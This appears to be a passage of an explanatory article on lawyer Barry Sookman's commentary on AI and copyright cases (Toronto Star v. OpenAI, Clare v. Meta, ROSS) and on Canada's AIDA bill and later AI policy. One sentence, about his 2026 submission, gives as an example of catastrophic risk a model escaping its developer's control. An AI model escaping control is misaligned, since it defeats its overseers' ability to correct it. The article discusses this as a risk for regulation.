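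After the refusal, a company that uses AI heavily in its research and wants a patent still needs to know how much a person must contribute. Copyright raises a similar question. Sookman later wrote about Thaler's unsuccessful attempt to register copyright in an image made by another of his systems. He also discussed *SURYAST*, a picture that an AI tool made by combining a photograph with the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, which the US Copyright Office refused to register. His later post on the two copyright decisions includes advice on how to prepare applications and credit the human contribution.

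The arrival of ChatGPT shifted Sookman's attention from AI's output to the material used to train it. In September 2023 he wrote about early American lawsuits by authors against OpenAI and Meta. He noticed that OpenAI had stressed fair use in its motion to dismiss, even though it was leaving the question of whether training on books was legal for a later stage. Days later he gave a keynote speech on AI and copyright at All In, a large AI conference in Montreal.

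### Advisory roles

Sookman has three advisory or policy connections related to AI:

- **Digital Supercluster.** He sits on the Wellness AI Ethics Committee, part of a project of this federally backed technology programme based in British Columbia, now called DIGITAL. In January 2024 he also spoke at a DIGITAL webinar with John Weigelt of Microsoft, about AI regulation and its effect on contracts.
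- **Connected Minds.** He is on the advisory board of this York University research programme, which studies how people and intelligent machines affect each other.
- **Macdonald-Laurier Institute.** The think tank has published his work on AI regulation.

These roles show that organisations working on AI wanted his advice. They don't show whether anyone followed it.

### Toronto Star v. OpenAI

Sookman now writes most about whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works, and which country's law applies. The main Canadian case began on November 28, 2024, according to *The OpenAI Copyright Lawsuit* (Osman, 2025). The plaintiffs include the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, Postmedia, the Canadian Press and the CBC. They say OpenAI copied their articles without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT, and they are suing for copyright infringement, breach of their websites' terms of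 use and unjust enrichment.

OpenAI asked the Ontario court not to hear the case. It argued that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had done the crawling and training elsewhere, according to Medicine Hat News' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025). In November 2025, Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court let the claim continue against six OpenAI companies and dismissed it against four others.

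Sookman (2025) thought the decision important but doubted some of its reasoning. In his comment he separates four questions that lawyers all call "jurisdiction":

- **Subject matter:** can this court decide this kind of dispute?
- **Personal jurisdiction:** does the court have power over these defendants?
- **Territoriality:** does the Canadian Copyright Act cover what they did?
- **Enforcement:** will the court make orders that take effect abroad?

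Justice Kimmel answered only the first two. On personal jurisdiction, the publishers had to show a "good arguable case" that at least one of several recognised links tied the dispute to Ontario. Justice Kimmel found three: some of the OpenAI companies did business in Ontario, some had arguably infringed copyright there, and the dispute involved contracts made there. OpenAI could still argue later that the Copyright Act did not apply to its conduct.

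Sookman objected to the reasoning on all three links. On doing business, the judge had relied on online activity, such as crawling websites and selling subscriptions, and on *Equustek*, in which the British Columbia courts found that Google did business in the province without offices or servers there. Sookman pointed to later Supreme Court decisions that he reads as requiring a physical presence. Hugh Stephens, a commentator on copyright and trade, cites Sookman's post but has no doubt that OpenAI does business in Canada. In *No Surprise*, he complains that the company wants the Canadian market without answering to Canadian courts. In 2012, the Supreme Court had left some room for his view on doing business when it declined to decide whether online trade alone could count as presence.

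Sookman's second objection matters most for AI. Justice Kimmel had used a test from *SOCAN v. Canadian Association of Internet Providers*, one of Sookman's own Supreme Court cases, based on the locations of the content provider, server and user. (His endnote cites a different *SOCAN* case, from 2012.) Sookman says the test applies to communicating a work to the public but not to copying it. For copying, he cites two federal court decisions in which only the place where the copy is made counts. Under that rule, if an OpenAI crawler reads an article on a Toronto server and saves it in Texas, the copying happens in Texas and the Canadian Act does not apply to it.

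Sookman also doubted that the publishers' terms of use bound OpenAI. The judge had relied on *Century 21*, a property listings case in which the court cited Sookman's treatise. Sookman replied that the court had considered whether the user knew of the terms and had accepted them. He asked how visible the publishers' terms were, whether their sites used robots.txt (a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid), and how an automated crawler could accept a contract. These are good questions for a trial, but at this early stage the publishers only had to show that their case was arguable.

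These arguments favour OpenAI, even though Sookman has often acted for copyright owners, including record and film clients.

On November 13, 2026, the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal in reasons by Justice B.W. Miller, so the case can continue in Ontario. BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) describes the lawsuit as the first in Canada over the use of copyrighted content to train generative AI. The court upheld the result Sookman had questioned a year earlier, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright. Sookman published a comment on the appeal on November 24.

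### Clare v. Meta and Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

On the day Sookman published that comment, the Federal Court struck out authors' claim in *Clare v. Meta*, a proposed class action over the training of Meta's Llama models. Justice Gagné did so because the copying and training had taken place in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). This reasoning is close to the argument about copying that Sookman had made in 2025.

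The ruling does not bind Ontario's courts, and similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec. The news publishers also have claims that the authors' loss does not settle, including breach of contract. But if other courts agree with the Federal Court, AI companies could avoid Canadian copyright claims over training by copying the works abroad.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points in a judgment) to build a competing legal search tool. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a US appeals court, held in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that this was not fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

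The court said that ROSS was not a generative AI case, and Sookman likewise stressed that the ruling has limited reach for generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that other copyright lawyers expect parties to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Thomson Reuters, the plaintiff, also publishes Sookman's treatise, a connection relevant to his comments on the case.

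Geist has drawn attention to a contrary decision from India. In July 2026 a judge refused to grant the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI, provisionally finding that training ChatGPT on news articles was fair dealing. Geist (2026) notes that the judge based this analysis on *CCH*, the Canadian case in which Sookman appeared in 2004. ANI had offered no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue, which helped OpenAI on the question of market harm. Geist thinks Canadian law already offers a way to decide such disputes. If the court in the Toronto Star case considers fair dealing, the Canadian publishers will have a strong reason to present the financial evidence that ANI did not.

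## His case against AIDA and his proposals for regulating AI

Sookman published his first long critique of AIDA in January 2023, seven months after the government tabled the bill. He developed it in blog posts, a think tank paper and testimony to INDU. He accepted that some AI systems need regulation, but wanted Canada to rely mainly on existing regulators and to wait before passing a general law.

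### What AIDA would have required

AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact systems", a term the bill left the government to define by regulation. In his January 2023 post, which quotes the bill at length, Sookman sets out what a business responsible for such a system would have had to do:

- identify and reduce the risks of harm and of biased output
- monitor whether those measures worked
- keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system
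- notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

"Biased output" meant a result that unjustifiably disadvantaged someone on a ground such as race, sex or disability. The minister could order a company to undergo an audit at its own expense, or to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

A company that broke these duties could be fined up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that caused serious harm, the maximum rose to $25 million or 5%, and individuals could go to prison for up to five years.

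### The January 2023 critique

Sookman mainly objected that Parliament would be voting on a law without knowing what it covered. He compared AIDA to "morphable puzzle pieces with no pictures of the puzzle on the box". He accepted that the constitution probably allows Parliament to delegate power this widely, but he thought elected members should settle questions such as how to weigh AI harms against free speech. He also thought a short comment period on draft regulations gives the public less influence than a committee study of a bill.

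Sookman also criticized AIDA's definition of "harm", which covered physical or psychological injury, property damage and economic loss, with no minimum. He warned that the bill could reach a robot vacuum cleaner that knocks over a flower pot. The example is a little unfair, because AIDA set higher thresholds for some purposes, such as "material" harm for notifying the minister. The main duties would have applied to the vacuum cleaner only if regulations classified it as high-impact, though nothing in the bill ruled that out.

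AIDA was also too narrow in exempting federal government institutions. Sookman thought public-sector uses might be the most important to regulate. He cited Robodebt, the automated Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, as the kind of error AIDA might address, but AIDA would have exempted a similar federal scheme in Canada.

He objected to giving so much power to one department, ISED, which would write the rules, enforce them and decide when to impose penalties. The new AI and Data Commissioner would be one of its own officials. He also doubted that ISED had the expertise to oversee AI in every industry.

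Sookman argued that some developers could not have met their duties under AIDA. Volunteers who write open-source software, for example, have no compliance department. A cloud company that rents out machine learning tools usually can't see what its customers build with them, so it can't assess the risks of each use. To comply, it might have to demand large amounts of data from customers.

Finally, Sookman thought AIDA came too soon. No country had a comparable national law, and he feared that Canadian companies slowed by regulation would never catch up with foreign rivals that had gathered data and users first. Yet his own post contains a reason to regulate AI early. In it, he wrote that governments had left the internet largely unregulated because they assumed its benefits would outweigh the harms, and that this assumption proved wrong.

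He also called the fines disproportionate, since the maximum under Canada's consumer product safety law is $5 million. The comparison is fair for ordinary breaches, but his own table shows that the Food and Drugs Act lets the court set the fine for the most serious offences involving medicines and other therapeutic products.

He preferred Britain's model, in which the government issued general principles and existing regulators applied them in their own fields. He also cited Israel's draft policy, though he disclosed in a footnote that part of his summary came from a query to OpenAI. If Parliament went ahead with AIDA, he wanted exemptions for small businesses, a right of appeal and an independent tribunal to set administrative penalties. ISED would keep responsibility for health and safety, while the justice minister and the Canadian Human Rights Commission would handle discrimination.

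### The government's reasons

The government promised an "agile" framework in AIDA's preamble, arguing that AI changes faster than Parliament can legislate, while ministers can update regulations fairly quickly. ChatGPT came out about five months after the government tabled the bill, and a fixed list of systems written in early 2022 could easily have left it out. The government planned to spend about two years on the regulations before enforcing them, which would have given businesses time to comment and prepare.

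The case for acting early was that existing laws are mostly enforced after someone has complained. A person turned down by a biased hiring system may never find out why, whereas AIDA would have required the company to look for bias beforehand. Sookman conceded part of this in his post, noting that the Canadian Human Rights Act covers only federally regulated businesses in the private sector, such as banks and airlines, and lacks some of AIDA's information-gathering tools.

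But rules can be flexible without the statute leaving out so much. The EU's draft AI Act listed high-risk uses and set conditions for adding more, so the list could grow within limits that legislators had approved. Sookman had the better argument on this point, and the government later moved towards the European model.

### The minister's amendments

In October 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, sent INDU a letter outlining changes to AIDA. In *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, Sookman (2023) called the proposals helpful but said they left many of the fundamental criticisms unanswered.

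The transcript of his November 28 testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology records him calling AIDA "unintelligible" and "an affront to parliamentary sovereignty". He had not yet seen the wording of the amendments. The government published it that day, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Federal Government Releases Proposed Amendments to Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*.

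Sookman proposed a solution to the committee based on a private member's bill in Britain's House of Lords. Under that bill, a minister could write the first AI regulations, but they would take effect only after both Houses approved them. The bill also set out principles for regulators, including thorough testing and a requirement that the benefits of a rule outweigh its burdens. He suggested that Canada could also let several ministers make regulations, with the health minister covering health care and the labour minister covering employment.

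Sookman's main advice was to set AIDA aside and start again. He said this would cause no delay, because AIDA's regulations would take two years anyway. That was optimistic, since a new bill would probably have needed regulations of its own.

Sookman examined the full amendments in a December 2023 post, *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, and expanded it into a paper, "Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws", which the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2024) published in June. The amendments addressed some of his objections, at least nominally.

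| Objection | What the amendments did | Sookman's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of high-impact systems | Listed initial uses and factors for adding others | The factors were a significant improvement, but the list was too broad and the factors did not bind the government |
| No threshold for harm | Treated the listed uses as high-impact without proof of risk | Still a problem |
| Public sector exempt | Listed AI used by courts and police, but kept the exemption for federal institutions | Regrettable |
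| ISED as sole regulator | Proposed a stronger role for the commissioner | The commissioner was still not independent of ISED |
| Impossible duties for developers | Tried to clarify who was responsible for what | Still caught researchers and open-source developers |
| Disproportionate penalties | No change that satisfied him | Still a problem |

The amendments also added rules for general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots. Sookman objected that these rules covered every such system, whatever its risk. The EU kept its heaviest duties for models that pose systemic risks, initially those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. This criticism was useful because it pointed to a workable alternative. His next comparison was weaker, because he cited a June 2023 article to claim that the EU Act does not directly target models, although his own paper describes the Act's rules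 for general-purpose models.

The paper's economic warnings also went well beyond its evidence. Sookman wrote that bad AI policy risked "a third world economic collapse". He suggested that Britain's reluctance to legislate might explain why Microsoft was investing £2.5 billion there "and not the EU". By the time the paper came out, Microsoft had announced investments of €3.2 billion in Germany and €4 billion in France.

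### Critics who wanted stronger rights

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, shared Sookman's frustration with the bill's gaps, and he quotes her comparison of its enforcement scheme to a sketch on a cocktail napkin. But she thought AIDA protected people too little. Its definition of harm covered individuals but not groups, even though a biased system can disadvantage a whole community. She also noted that the minister could shut down a system for causing imminent "harm" but perhaps not for producing biased results, because the bill defined the two separately.

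Sookman tentatively replied that these might be "features rather than bugs", since product safety law also focuses on individuals and human rights commissions can already make orders about discrimination. His own recommendation to give those commissions new powers weakens this reply.

Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, objected most strongly to the process. In a 2023 article that Sookman later cited, he called the government's meetings on the bill "consultation theatre". In its *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, OpenMedia asked for proper consultation with Indigenous peoples and for a permanent parliamentary committee to review the law regularly.

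Kristen Thomasen, a law professor representing the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, testified alongside Sookman in November 2023. Like him, she wanted Parliament to separate AIDA from Bill C-27 and rethink it. If the bill went ahead, however, she wanted to remove the high-impact threshold, so that regulations could set different duties for many more systems. She asked for public audits of privacy and equality, because developers often fail to foresee discrimination.

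These critics agreed that AIDA needed more public debate, but they would have wanted different changes in a second draft. A narrower law with fewer duties for developers would have addressed much of Sookman's critique but little of Thomasen's.

### His 2026 proposals

AIDA was dead by the time Sookman returned to INDU on June 1, 2026. In his written submission, he proposed that Canada regulate uses of AI that pose high risks to the public rather than the underlying technology. Under his proposal, Health Canada would oversee medical AI and OSFI would oversee AI in banks, with one department coordinating. Any new rules, he wrote, should match laws that AI companies already have to follow. He had American state laws in mind and expressly excluded the EU AI Act.

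He was more specific when members questioned him. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), he said the government should "pick and choose" as the states had done, and gave child protection, transparency and potential catastrophes as examples.

He made an exception to his general caution about regulation for increasingly autonomous frontier systems, the most advanced AI models. His submission defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. He pointed to laws in California and New York that cover frontier developers, and one in Montana on AI that controls critical infrastructure.

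This exception fits awkwardly with his rule about regulating uses. The California and New York laws apply to companies because of the models they develop, before anyone uses those models for a particular purpose. Canada also has no obvious existing regulator for frontier models, and Sookman did not suggest one. Samuel Buteau of ControlAI, a non-profit that testified later that afternoon, went much further than Sookman and asked Canada to lead an international coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI.

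### A right in AI-derived data

Another witness at the same hearing ran a space company that uses AI to process data from spacecraft. Copyright generally requires a human author, so such a company might pay for a satellite and an AI system and then be unable to stop rivals from copying the results. Sookman proposed protecting this kind of investment with a new property right, separate from copyright and similar to the one the EU created for databases.

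He compared such data to seismic surveys, which an Alberta court had found eligible for copyright. The survey company still lost that case because federal law let regulators release its data after a confidentiality period.

The European model also has problems. The EU's top court ruled in 2004 that the database right protects investment in collecting existing data but not in creating new data, and much AI-derived data would be new. The European Commission's first review, in 2005, found no proof that the right had increased database production. A Canadian version would therefore need different wording and better evidence that companies need it. It would also have to let scientists and competitors use basic facts.

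### Does regulation slow AI down?

Sookman's claim that AI-specific laws slow deployment rests mainly on his experience. He told INDU that contract talks dragged on, and sometimes stopped, while AIDA was pending. His account is worth taking seriously because he has negotiated hundreds of technology agreements, but he gave no count of delayed deals and no examples that others could check. He also works for the kinds of businesses that would bear the cost of regulation.

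AIDA never came into force, so Sookman's experience shows the effect of an uncertain proposal. A clear law might have sped up some of those talks. He acknowledges in his submission that regulation may sometimes be necessary to resolve uncertainty.

His other evidence has similar limits. In 2023 he cited a survey in which half of European AI start-ups feared that the EU's AI Act would slow innovation, but the survey measured expectations before the Act became law. In December 2024, in a post listed on his blog's *AIDA* page, he cited OpenAI's decision to withhold its video model Sora from the EU and Britain as a warning about overregulation. But Britain had no general AI law at the time, and its approach was the one he recommended. OpenAI released Sora in both markets within three months.

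He also disputes that regulation encourages people to use AI by making them trust it. He says organisations adopt AI because it is useful, despite their worries, and that adoption sped up while Canada had no federal AI law. Statistics Canada's figures support this. The share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1% to 12.2% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025. The increase shows that adoption can grow without such a law, but not whether a good law would have made it grow faster.

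Sookman adds in his submission that the EU has gained no measurable advantage in adoption from its law, but he cites no data. Eurostat found that the share of EU firms with at least ten employees using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. The Canadian and European surveys count different businesses, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Most of the EU Act's duties for high-risk systems also hadn't taken effect when Sookman testified, so Europe is a poor test for either side. Brian Gallant of Space Canada, an industry group, told the same panel that successful adoption would require safeguards and trust, but he also offered no measurements.

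### An illustration: a bank's credit-scoring model

Suppose the bank in the earlier example, which buys an AI system to screen loan applications, has annual revenue of $50 billion. The system's scoring model relies partly on postal codes, so it gives lower scores to people from some ethnic groups.

Under AIDA as tabled, the bank and the vendor would each have had to assess whether the model was high-impact, using criteria that did not yet exist. If it was, they would have had to look for bias, reduce it and keep checking. The bank would also have had to publish a description of the model. Breaking these duties could have cost the bank up to $1.5 billion, or 3% of its revenue. The minister's 2023 amendments would have made the model high-impact, because their list included AI that decides who can get a service.

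Under Sookman's approach, the bank would deal mainly with OSFI, whose guideline on model risk already covers AI. OSFI knows how banks use models and could review this model as part of its normal supervision. But its main concern is whether the bank is financially sound, and a model can be profitable while treating some applicants unfairly. The Canadian Human Rights Commission would have to deal with the discrimination. It can start a case itself but often depends on complaints, and a rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved.

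In 2023, Sookman proposed giving the commission stronger investigative powers and raising the penalties for discrimination. Those changes could allow his system to protect the applicant about as well as AIDA would have, with less duplication. If they weren't made, the bank would have simpler rules but the applicant would have weaker protection. Parliament would have to pass an act to make the changes, and provinces would have to make similar ones to cover lenders outside federal jurisdiction.

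### After AIDA

INDU began its clause-by-clause review of Bill C-27 in April 2024 and never finished it. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament on January 6, 2025, ending the session and all pending government bills. AIDA died without a final vote, so its failure is weak evidence of whether Sookman's criticisms had persuaded Parliament.

The next government, under Mark Carney, put more weight on getting people to use AI. It released its strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026, soon after Sookman's second appearance. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, explained in an interview in *Q&A* the next month why he considers AI a foundational technology and why Canada needs digital services of its own (Nichols, 2026).

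Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that the government also introduced two narrower bills that June. One would make social media platforms ban children under 16, and the other would update privacy law. The privacy bill was to include protections for children's data, according to Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data*. Neither bill was a general AI law like AIDA. They targeted specific harms, which is close to what Sookman had recommended, though the timing makes it unlikely that his June testimony influenced them.

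Solomon said of frontier systems in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Canada has also joined an AI safety declaration, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* questions how much it can achieve. The American state laws that Sookman mentioned to INDU are binding.
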